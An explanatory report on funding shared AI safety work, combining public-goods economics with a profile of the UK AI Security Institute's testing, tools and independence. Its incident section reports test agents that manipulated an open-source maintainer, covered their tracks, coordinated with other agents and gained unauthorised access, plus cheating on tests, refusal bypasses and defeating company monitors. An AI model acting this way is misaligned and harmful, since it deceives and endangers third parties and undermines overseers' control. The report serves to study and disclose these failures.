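# Who should provide and pay for shared AI safety work: state bodies, developer consortia or both

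## What shared AI safety work is, and why too little of it gets paid for

AI safety work is the effort to find out how AI systems could cause serious harm and to prevent it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of this work themselves, testing and adjusting their own products at their own expense. But some safety work is useful to many parties. Every developer and government can use a procedure for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, whoever devised the procedure. They can also use the software that runs the test, or a warning that criminals have found a new way around a model's safeguards.

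Several types of organisation provide this shared work. State bodies are government agencies or institutes that do or fund it, such as the taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Developer consortia are organisations that AI companies join voluntarily and fund together, such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In mixed models, state and industry share the funding, the work or the control. Economists have long debated which arrangement suits goods that benefit people who did not pay for them, mostly using lighthouses, national defence and charities as examples. Their results apply to AI safety, with some exceptions.

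### Five kinds of work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its release, by arrangement with its developer. They might spend a few weeks trying to get the model to plan a cyberattack or explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, and then tell the developer what worked.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on the same tasks. Open tools are software that anyone may download to build or run tests, such as AISI's Inspect. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an undated Oxford Martin School memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests that state bodies publish more such tools. Safety research looks for methods that make models more reliable or easier to inspect. Threat reports describe how people have misused or attacked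 models, so that other developers can watch for the same pattern.

How hard it is to get anyone to pay for shared AI safety work depends largely on whether one person's use leaves less for others, and whether the supplier can keep people out. Paul Samuelson, an American economist, described goods with the first property, those that everybody can use without leaving less for others, in 1954. Richard Musgrave added the second test a few years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A public good, such as national defence, can be used without leaving less for others, and its supplier cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. A club good can also be shared by many people without being used up, but its supplier can turn non-members away, as a cinema does with people who have no ticket. A private good, such as food, is used up by the person who consumes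 it, and the seller can refuse people who do not pay.

| Kind of work | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep non-payers out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one model before release | Yes for the testers' time, no for the public's safety | Yes for the detailed findings, no for the public's safety | Partly a private service |
| Benchmark with published questions | Only in so far as developers train on the questions | No | Public good that ages |
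| Benchmark with a held-out test set | Yes, each extra user adds a risk of leaks | Yes | Club good that wears out |
| Open tools | No | No, by design | Public good |
| Safety research | No | For a time, through secrecy or patents | Public good once published |
| Threat reports | Not among defenders, though attackers can read them too | Yes | Club or public, as the provider chooses |

A benchmark score is informative only if the model has not seen the questions before. If the questions and answers end up in the text a model learns from, its score rises without any improvement in ability. Some benchmark builders therefore keep a held-out test set, a set of secret questions that nobody can train on. The questions become harder to keep secret as more parties use them, because any copy could leak and a developer that runs the test on its own servers could record each question. Giving a copy to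 a tenth user therefore leaves the first nine less sure what their scores mean. A provider can slow the loss of secrecy by running the test itself and sharing only the scores. It can also write new questions, which is a recurring expense.

Testing a single company's model is closer to consultancy. If a specialist in biological weapons spends two weeks on one developer's model, no other developer gets that time. The findings concern that model, and its developer can fix the faults before customers see them and tell buyers and regulators that outsiders have tested it. The public gets a safer release, and nobody can be excluded from that benefit, but rival developers learn little unless the testers publish their methods. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from the economist Mancur Olson, in which people whose windows overlook a parade watch for free while those in the stands buy tickets.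 There is a fair case for charging the developer for its private benefit and funding the public benefit in some other way.

The boundary between public goods and club goods can also shift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radio broadcasts could not be restricted to subscribers until digital technology made that possible. A threat report is a club good while only members can read it, and becomes a public good once it is posted online. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computing power, research money and specialised talent that go into the work are scarce and easy to withhold, whereas the resulting knowledge tends to spread through the field even when its owner restricts it for a while. A body that publishes everything for free therefore still has to outbid AI companies for staff.

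### Free-riding, with numbers

Free-riding means benefiting from shared work while leaving the cost to others. David Hume observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the idea from Hume to Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the first book-length study of it. Olson argued that the problem gets worse as the group grows. He proposed tying a private benefit to membership, as a trade union does when it offers members cheaper insurance. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI, writing that a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure, captures only part of the benefit, and knows that it will gain from any safety work others do. They say the same of states.

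An invented example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose there are five developers and total yearly spending on shared safety work is G million pounds. Each developer gains 4 ln G and the public gains 80 ln G, for a total of 100 ln G. The natural logarithm, ln, rises fast at first and then ever more slowly, which suits work where the most urgent tests come first. One more pound of spending adds 4/G to each developer's gain, 80/G to the public's and 100/G to the total.

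A developer acting alone spends another pound only if that pound brings it more than a pound in benefit. The next pound brings it 4/G, where G is total spending, so it stops when G reaches 4. All five developers benefit from the same total, so once they have spent 4 between them, say 0.8 each, none of them wants to add anything. If the five decide jointly, they count one another's gains and spend until 20/G = 1, which gives a total of 20, or 4 each. If every benefit is counted, the condition becomes 100/G = 1, which gives a total of 100.

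A national government falls in between. If its own citizens and firms receive 30 of the 100 units of benefit, it has reason to spend until 30/G = 1, or G = 30. It does not count the other 70 units because they go abroad.

| Who decides | Units of benefit counted | Total spending (£m) | Net gain to everyone over separate action (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Five developers jointly | 20 | 20 | 145 |
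| One state, for its own citizens and firms | 30 | 30 | 175 |
| Everyone's benefits together | 100 | 100 | 226 |

The rule behind the last row comes from Samuelson, who showed in 1954 that the supply of such a good is best when the extra benefits of more spending, added up across everybody, equal the extra cost. His two-and-a-half-page paper drew strong criticism and founded a branch of economics, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009). Samuelson later traced the theory to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

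The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumption that benefits rise logarithmically with spending. With these numbers, a consortium delivers nearly two-thirds of the attainable gain for a fifth of the ideal spending, because the first money spent produces most of the benefit. If the hundredth million were nearly as useful as the tenth, a consortium would deliver a much smaller share of the gain. Nobody has measured how quickly the returns to AI safety spending diminish.

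Suppose the five have agreed to spend 20 in total and one of them leaves, saving its 4. The remaining four now count only 16 units of benefit, so they spend 16. The leaver loses 4 ln(20/16), or about 0.9, and is 3.1 better off overall. A developer gains by leaving however small the group becomes. Even one that leaves a single remaining partner saves 4 and loses 2.8. The others could threaten to disband if anyone leaves, in which case the leaver would lose more than it saved. But the threat is hard to believe, because the four are better off continuing to spend 16 than letting the total fall to 4.

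A developer that leaves is worse off if the other four can deny it everything they produce. It must then pay for its own work, on which it would spend 4, so it saves nothing and loses 4 ln(20/4), or about 6.4. This gives consortia a reason to keep their threat reports for members, but the public and developers outside the group then lose the use of work that would cost nothing to share.

The same numbers illustrate Olson's point about size. If the developers' 20 units were divided among ten firms instead of five, separate action would yield a total of 2. If one firm held all 20, it would spend 20 unprompted. The public, with 80 of the 100 units, corresponds to Hume's thousand neighbours. Five frontier developers are more like his two, so an agreement among them is at least conceivable.

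### Grants, matching and levies

When too little is spent on shared safety work, a state grant may not increase the total, because developers can cut their own spending in response. Suppose developers acting separately want a total of 4 and the state gives a flat grant of 2. They cut their own spending from 4 to 2, and the total stays at 4. This fall in private contributions when the state pays for the same work is called crowding out. A grant increases the total only if it exceeds 4, by which point developers have stopped spending altogether. A grant of 10, for example, produces a total of 10, of which 6 is new. If the state pays 30 outright where a consortium had been spending 20, it displaces all of the consortium's money and gets 10 of extra work for its 30.

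The theory behind the example is more general. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proved that a small redistribution of wealth among people who all contribute to a public good leaves its total unchanged, because the contributors adjust their own payments until they have undone what the government did. The paper also analysed how far government provision displaces private giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review what followed and credit Peter Warr and Russell Roberts, writing in the early 1980s, with the result that a contribution from tax revenue displaces private money one for one. This holds only if the set of contributors stays the same, and the total does change if the state takes money from people who were giving nothing and hands it to people who were contributing. In the example, though, the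 developers want the same total however rich they are, so a flat grant does not raise it, whoever pays the tax.

A matching grant instead lowers the price of the work to a private party, by adding a set amount to each pound the party contributes. If the state covers a share s of every pound, a developer acting alone spends until 4/G equals 1 − s. To reach G = 100, 1 − s must be 0.04, so the state has to pay 96 of the 100, or £24 for every £1 from the developer. Developers acting jointly spend until 20/G equals 1 − s, so the state has to pay 80 of the 100, or £4 for every £1 from them.

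Matching looks even better for the government that cares only about its own 30 units. It needs to cover just a third of each pound to lift a consortium from 20 to 30, which costs it 10 instead of the 30 it would spend paying for everything itself.

In theory, then, a mixed model has an advantage, but it is easy to get wrong. The right subsidy rate depends on whether the firms act alone or together, which a finance ministry may not know. If it offers 80% to firms that do not coordinate, the total is only 20. If it offers 96% to firms that do coordinate, they spend until 20/G = 0.04, which is 500, and this wastes so much that society as a whole would have been better off with the original 4. The state also cannot rely on asking the firms what the work is worth to them, because a firm that expects to pay according to its answer has a reason to understate it.

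The effect of a subsidy also depends on who is taxed to fund it. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) derives a case in which the government taxes the contributors themselves, subsidises their contributions and spends what is left on the same good. The total provided then stays the same whatever the subsidy rate. The 80% and 96% above are based on the assumption that other taxpayers pay. Faias and colleagues also cite more encouraging results, including one that small matching grants always leave everyone better off if everyone is already contributing.

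The state can also compel firms to contribute through a levy, a compulsory charge that goes to a shared purpose. British lighthouses are a classic case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could stop a passing ship from using the light, so the authorities charged shipowners at the ports by the ton. In the example, a levy of 4 on each developer would raise the same 20 as the consortium, but no developer could leave. The levy could rise to about 11 each, or about 57 in total, before developers would be better off acting separately. A levy of 20 each would pay for the full 100 but leave every developer about 6 worse off than if they had acted separately, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

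Whether that is unfair depends on what the payment is for. Developers should not pay for everyone else's share if they are buying a service, but there is a good case that they should if they are creating the risk the tests are meant to detect. Thurnherr and colleagues also lean towards developers paying more, for a slightly different reason. AI companies stand to gain most from advanced models, they argue, and so should arguably carry most of the cost of evaluating them.

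### What the arithmetic leaves out

People give more than this theory predicts. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that under the standard model the share of people who contribute falls to zero as the population grows. Actual charitable giving doesn't follow this pattern, so he concluded that donors must have other motives. For a company, the most likely motive is reputation. Suppose each pound a developer spends on shared safety work earns it 50p of goodwill with customers, staff and regulators. The developer then keeps spending until 4/G = 0.5, and total spending when developers act separately doubles to 8. If the goodwill earned per pound falls as a firm gives more, state money also no longer displaces private money pound for pound.

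Measured crowding out is far from complete. The encyclopedia reports studies of American public radio in which a dollar of government money reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents. In laboratory games, where students choose how much of a small sum to put into a common pot, they typically contribute 40% to 60% of the ideal amount, and less when they play repeatedly. But the behaviour of thousands of radio listeners is a poor guide to that of five companies with finance departments. SEMATECH, a US research consortium for which the state paid half, provides a closer measurement. Theory cannot settle how large the effect is. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

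Taxes also cost the economy more than the money they raise, because they discourage some of the activity being taxed. If each pound of revenue cost the economy £1.25, the best total for a state that paid for everything would be 80 instead of 100. This favours arrangements in which firms pay part of the cost, so that the state can raise less tax.

It is also wrong to assume that a pound buys the same safety work whoever spends it. Only a developer can give access to a model before release, so a government with £100 million and no agreement with the companies cannot do pre-deployment testing. Much of the expertise is also inside the companies. But a test that a developer designs and marks for itself is less useful to the public than the same test from someone with nothing to gain from a good result. I think these are larger gaps than the missing motives, because they affect what kind of body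 can do the work as well as how much money is available.

Adding up the pounds is another simplification. In an early application of the public-good idea to AI, AI Impacts (2016) borrowed a classification from the economist Scott Barrett. Some goods, such as cutting carbon emissions, depend on everyone's total effort, some on the weakest effort, and some, such as deflecting an asteroid, on the single best effort. AI Impacts put the technical problems of AI safety in the last group, assuming that governments would build advanced AI. Blomquist and colleagues divide safety work among the groups. In their account, shared testing standards need wide participation, basic monitoring is only as good as it is in the laxest country, and a breakthrough in proving software correct would need to happen only once. If a good depends on the single best effort, five developers spending 0.8 each on rival attempts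 may achieve less than the total of 4 suggests.

### Doubts about the label

Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors from institutions in China, Europe, the United States and elsewhere, examine the phrase "global public good" without recommending a particular policy. They find the phrase useful because it explains why markets and single governments underinvest and gives states a reason to pool effort, but they also have several doubts about it.

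One risk of calling safety a good that the whole world should supply is that nobody takes responsibility for it. A handful of companies and states build the most capable systems and can reasonably be held responsible, but this framing may let them off. The paper argues for starting with national and regional arrangements, as happened in nuclear, aviation and food safety, so that it stays clear who is responsible for what. It also warns that companies may invest less in safety if they must bear the cost and share the results, which would recreate the free-rider problem that sharing was meant to solve. Safety requirements written elsewhere may also slow developing countries' access to the technology.

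The most relevant doubt about the five kinds of work is that safety and capability are hard to separate. A better method for seeing inside a model may help people oversee it and also help someone build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues list work that can be separated from capability, including monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident response procedures, and work that cannot, such as technical research on making models pursue intended goals. Evaluations appear on both lists, depending on how sophisticated they are. Open tools and threat reports are therefore fairly easy to separate from capability work, while safety research is the hardest. For the sensitive part, they suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, which would deliberately turn a public good into a club good.

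### Paying, doing the work and deciding

None of this settles who should carry out the tests, because one body can pay for them, another can run them, and a third can decide what to test and what to publish. Developers could pay a levy that funds an independent laboratory to run the evaluations, while a state agency chooses the topics and releases the findings. A developer could also pay a tester directly, choose the questions itself and keep the right to suppress the report.

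Thurnherr and colleagues make a similar distinction, and divide the work further into developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting the result. They argue that companies should bear most of the cost of this work, but not that companies should do it, since a firm that assesses its own product has a reason to find it safe. An outside tester that depends on repeat business from the companies it tests also has a reason to please them.

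The memo describes four ways to get an evaluation developed. A state institute can do it alone, which is secure and independent but expensive, and does little to build up other testers. The institute can work jointly with contractors, which brings in expertise but takes effort to coordinate. An institute or a company can fund third parties to work independently, which encourages experiment but makes quality harder to control. Or AI companies can do it themselves, which is cheap and draws on the most expertise, but they have a conflict of interest.

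The paper lists eight criteria for choosing among these, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: what expertise it requires, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent it is, and whether the developer of the test has a real incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works. The first step is to identify who is capable of developing the evaluation, and the second is to determine which of them are quick and independent enough to be suitable.

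The authors apply their criteria to three cases. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may draw on classified material and needs deep access to the model, so a state institute should develop it in-house. A study of whether a model helps people work towards such weapons using unclassified information needs biologists but little access, so the authors would have the state fund several third parties, and perhaps oblige companies to develop tests that others can verify. They reach the same answer for tests that try to misuse a model for hacking with only an ordinary user's access. The criteria are unweighted and often conflict, because the party with the most skill and access usually has the worst incentives. The authors accept that their framework is too coarse to decide every case. In practice, much depends on verifiability, because a company's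 own test is tolerable if an outsider could tell that it was a bad one.

Separating the jobs is a defence against capture, which happens when the firms a body should be checking, or politicians with their own ends, gain control of its findings or rules. Olson gave a reason to expect capture by firms, which is that small, tightly organised groups tend to get more than their share of influence in a democracy because each member has enough at stake to make an effort. In the example, raising spending from 20 to 100 through a levy would cost each developer nearly £10 million a year. It would be worth about £129 million to the public, but that is roughly £2 a head for a population of 60 million, and few people would write to their representative over that amount.

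Thurnherr and colleagues propose that state bodies act as brokers, negotiating access and terms for testers so that they depend less on the companies whose models they examine. This guards against pressure from industry but not from ministers. They do see a danger in relying on the state alone, because public budgets are under strain in some countries and an institute that did all the testing would be a single point of failure.

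## The UK AI Security Institute: testing and tools paid for by taxpayers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most capable AI models, often before their release. According to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, it is the best-funded agency that tests such models.

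The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair that June, the department had a single AI researcher, according to AISI (2024). By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff.

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. The Mint column also mentions £240 million from the government in 2025, which is about three and a half years' funding at that rate and so probably a settlement for several years. A further £120 million followed in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period this covers. If it comes on top of the £66 million and covers three years, AISI will have about £106 million a year. AISI also has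 priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it could not have afforded from its own budget.

### Access by invitation

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its access dates back to 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic promised Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, that the government could evaluate their models before release. Kore and Dhawan recount this history in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* and note that most such institutes have no regulatory powers. AISI later signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced partnerships with the voice company ElevenLabs and with Microsoft in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also work with AISI voluntarily, and Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers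 have given it deep access to their systems.

Deep access includes the right to test a model without some of its protections. Developers normally run filters, called classifiers, alongside a model to block requests such as those for help with hacking. AISI can have these switched off to measure what the model can do, not just what the filters let through. Ordinary customers cannot do this, nor can most outside testers, who tend to get limited access and little time.

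In return, developers learn how their safeguards fail. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct questions, so they turned to a custom algorithm. A developer that hears about a weakness before release can fix it before criminals find it. AISI also tries to defeat the internal systems that companies use to monitor their own models. Some of this help is hard to buy elsewhere because, as AISI argued in 2024, state testers can bring national security knowledge.

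AISI could charge developers for this help, but it lists no fees from them among its resources. Developers appear to get the service free, at British taxpayers' expense, and they do not charge AISI for access.

The public learns less from AISI's tests than the developers do. AISI's first detailed reports on named models covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both in late 2024. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only those two when AISI had tested 22 models without naming them. Testers could get around the safeguards on all 22, but a buyer could not tell which model's safeguards took longest to defeat. In December 2025 AISI published a survey of trends that tracked the best result so far in each field, again without ranking the companies. Named results have become more common since. Kore and Dhawan add that AISI keeps some details of its methods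 confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to the tests, and that it never certifies a model as safe.

AISI has good reason to keep its methods secret, because a leaked test is of little use. Anonymity is harder to defend, because it makes testing more comfortable for the companies whose goodwill AISI needs but prevents customers from using the results to choose between those companies.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

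"The Last Ones" is one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Experts built it to resemble a company network, with about 20 machines in four sections, and left weaknesses for an attacker to find. The attacker is an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it type commands and read the results. It starts with a connection to the network but, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, no login details. Its goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database.

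The agent can't reach the database directly. It has to map the network, break into a weakly protected machine, steal login details and use them to move to the next machine. It must also take unfamiliar programs apart to see how they work. The attack has 32 steps in nine groups, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The score reflects how far the agent gets.

The agent has the tools that come with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. The model repeatedly decides what to do, issues a command and reads the output. When the record of its work grows too long, the software condenses it. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt, and now usually makes ten attempts per model. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

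No model had completed the whole attack before April 2026, when AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run.

| Model | Published | Result on "The Last Ones" |
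|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | No complete attack, 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025 |
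| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | July 2026 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed. AISI takes this as a sign that a model can change noticeably between releases, so a tester who sees it only once may miss a more capable version.

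The range is also easier to attack than a real network, because nobody defends it and an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

An attempt at the test with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85 in model use, or $850 for ten attempts. Most of the expense is in building the range and paying people who can interpret the results. Once the range exists, testing another model costs very little more, so it would be wasteful for five developers or twenty governments each to build their own.

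However, the investment loses value quickly. Models had completed both ranges by May 2026. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks was also near the limit of what it could measure, since Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences. Tests can become too easy even if nobody leaks them, so their provider needs a steady income to replace them.

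### Inspect: free software for other testers

AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, which it released in spring 2024. With Inspect, teams don't have to write their own programs to put questions to a model, record what happens and mark the results. A test in Inspect has three parts, called datasets, solvers and scorers.

The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver controls how the model tackles them. The simplest solver sends the question and waits for a reply, while a more elaborate one gives the model tools and lets it work for hundreds of turns. The scorer marks the outcome, either by comparing it with the stored answer or by having another model grade it. A researcher who has written 200 chemistry questions can run them on a different company's model by changing one setting, or find out whether web access raises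 the score by changing only the solver. A colleague can reuse her scorer for biology.

AISI's *Inspect* (2026) carries the MIT licence, which allows people to copy, change and sell the software. AISI develops it with Meridian Labs, where Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, works. AISI said in June 2026 that more than 240 people had contributed to the main program, and that a companion library, Inspect Evals, held over 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains the library.

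Volunteers reduce the cost of such a library but do not eliminate it, because somebody has to check their contributions. Generality Labs now accepts code changes to *Inspect Evals* only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults or list a test they host themselves.

Developers have released their own testing software. OpenAI published a framework called Evals in March 2023, a year before Inspect, and invited outsiders to add tests, which gave it a supply of tests for improving its own models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which it built on Inspect. In Petri, one model questions another in simulated conversations and a third grades the transcripts.

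Inspect displaced some private work on testing software, but that work duplicated what the state had built, and dropping it freed engineers for work that nobody else was doing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Apollo still tests models, and it now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, built its own platform on Inspect, to which it also contributes code.

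Inspect has probably drawn in more private effort than it has displaced. A framework is useful only with tests to run on it, so a free one makes writing tests more worthwhile. The evidence is thin, though, because AISI chose which satisfied users to quote, and nobody has compared developers' spending on such software before and after 2024. A free set of finished tests could have a different effect, since a company might run those and write fewer of its own.

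### Expertise, independence and ministers

Kore and Dhawan report that AI companies offer much higher pay than institutes, which compete through the appeal of public service and arrangements such as sabbaticals and joint university posts. AISI has still more than tripled its technical staff since 2024. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The movement of staff between developers and AISI also creates a risk of capture, because a researcher who may want a job at a developer has some reason not to embarrass it. Because so many results are anonymous, outsiders would struggle to tell whether this has ever softened a finding.

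AISI's links to security agencies give it an advantage that a developer consortium could not easily copy. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns findings about AI attacks into advice for businesses. AISI can also handle the classified material needed for some weapons tests.

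AISI is also financially independent of the companies it tests, which is the strongest argument for a taxpayer-funded institute. A private tester may lose its next contract over an unwelcome result, whereas AISI gets its £66 million whatever it finds. But a company that dislikes AISI's findings could still stop cooperating, or hand over its next models later and with less information, and AISI could not compel it to do more. This is less of a problem for open-weight models, which AISI can download and test without permission, but those models trail the frontier. AISI therefore depends most on companies' cooperation when it tests the most advanced models.

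Ministers who want AI companies' investment and products may not welcome a harsh AISI report about them. In October 2026 the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a new state laboratory for biological security. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the gift is worth up to three times AISI's stated annual budget. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the 2025 announcement of AISI's new name included a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who looked forward to the use of his company's model in British public services and promised to keep working with AISI.

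Ministers can also change what AISI works on. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it responsibility for both safety and security. An early plan, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, included research on how AI affects individuals and society. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reports that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a team to work on criminal misuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory among its partners.

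Bias and freedom of speech were now outside AISI's remit. Kore and Dhawan also found quieter changes on its website, where "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" and a reference to unequal outcomes disappeared. They cite Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of technology, who warned that a whole range of harms could go unaddressed. Kyle could make these changes without a vote in Parliament because AISI is part of his department and no statute protects its remit.

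The remit narrowed, but less than some critics expected. Kore and Dhawan wrote that the new remit left no room for the long-term effects of AI. Since then AISI has published research on whether chatbots mislead voters, whether they flatter their users and how much they raise productivity at work. It also studies how people might keep control of systems more capable than today's, and it runs the Alignment Project, a research fund with money from companies and charities as well as the state. But bias is not among the research areas it now lists. A different minister could narrow the list further, or add bias back, just as quickly.

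### When the test becomes the hazard

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AISI exercise that went wrong in July 2026. The exercise compared an established cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had asked for, some of them aimed at real people and organisations.

In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also left messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering help to other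 agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what the earlier ones had left.

AISI found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates apply only to an unusual set-up. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI does not know how far the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning, and it found no evidence of actual harm.

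The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but it had not been monitoring the evaluation itself for such behaviour. AISI accepts that open internet access was a tolerable risk with weaker models, and that it did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It had some warning. In April it had found that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments could work out which organisation was running it, and a week before the incident it reported cheating in all its cyber capability tests.

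State ownership probably had little to do with the failure. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports it alongside incidents at Irregular, a private company whose test environments Anthropic and OpenAI used. Set-up errors there let models reach the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations. AISI had left the connection open on purpose, which is arguably a worse mistake, but both mistakes came from trying to make tests realistic.

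The incident shows that testing can burden outsiders, a drawback missing from the usual case for more testing. People who had not agreed to take part, including an unpaid software maintainer, had to deal with the agents, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt from succeeding. More testing by more organisations would expose more people in this way unless every organisation contains its agents well. This is a reason to have shared standards for containment, and perhaps to rely on a few well-equipped testers rather than many poorly equipped ones.

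AISI published its account a week after the alert and said that METR would review the incident independently. It promised to control internet access more tightly and monitor tests while they run. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that finding such behaviour was exactly what AISI was for. That is only partly convincing, since the evaluation was not set up to look for such behaviour and AISI's own choices had helped make it possible. Still, the October Budget increased AISI's funding and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents.

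AISI also kept its access to developers' models afterwards. By the end of September it had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, this time in simulations, and reported that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI could therefore publish an unflattering result about OpenAI two months after an embarrassment involving the company. This counts against the view that voluntary access makes a tester timid, though one case doesn't prove that access is secure.

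### British money, American models

American companies make most of the frontier models that AISI tests, and people everywhere use them. If AISI finds a weakness and Anthropic repairs it, a hospital in Ohio gains as much as one in Leeds. The British public pays £66 million a year for AISI, about £1 a head, and everyone else pays nothing. That gives Britain reason to spend too little, and the shortfall grows if other governments do less testing because Britain does it. The United States spends far less on its equivalent body.

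Britain gets some benefits that it could not get by waiting for others to publish. Its security agencies learn early what new models can do, its officials can consult in-house experts, and its testers can influence a developer's safeguards before release. Only a country that does the work gets these benefits, and they probably explain why Britain pays for it at all. They are also a reason to keep some findings private, which makes those findings less useful to everyone else.

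Governments set up an international network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members share methods more than money. Kore and Dhawan list four projects: a common protocol for evaluations, a database of AI incidents, open safety benchmarks and training for new institutes. AISI has published more about joint methods than about the other projects. In July 2025 it reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks. By 2026 the network was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members met in Seoul that July to work on best practice for evaluations.

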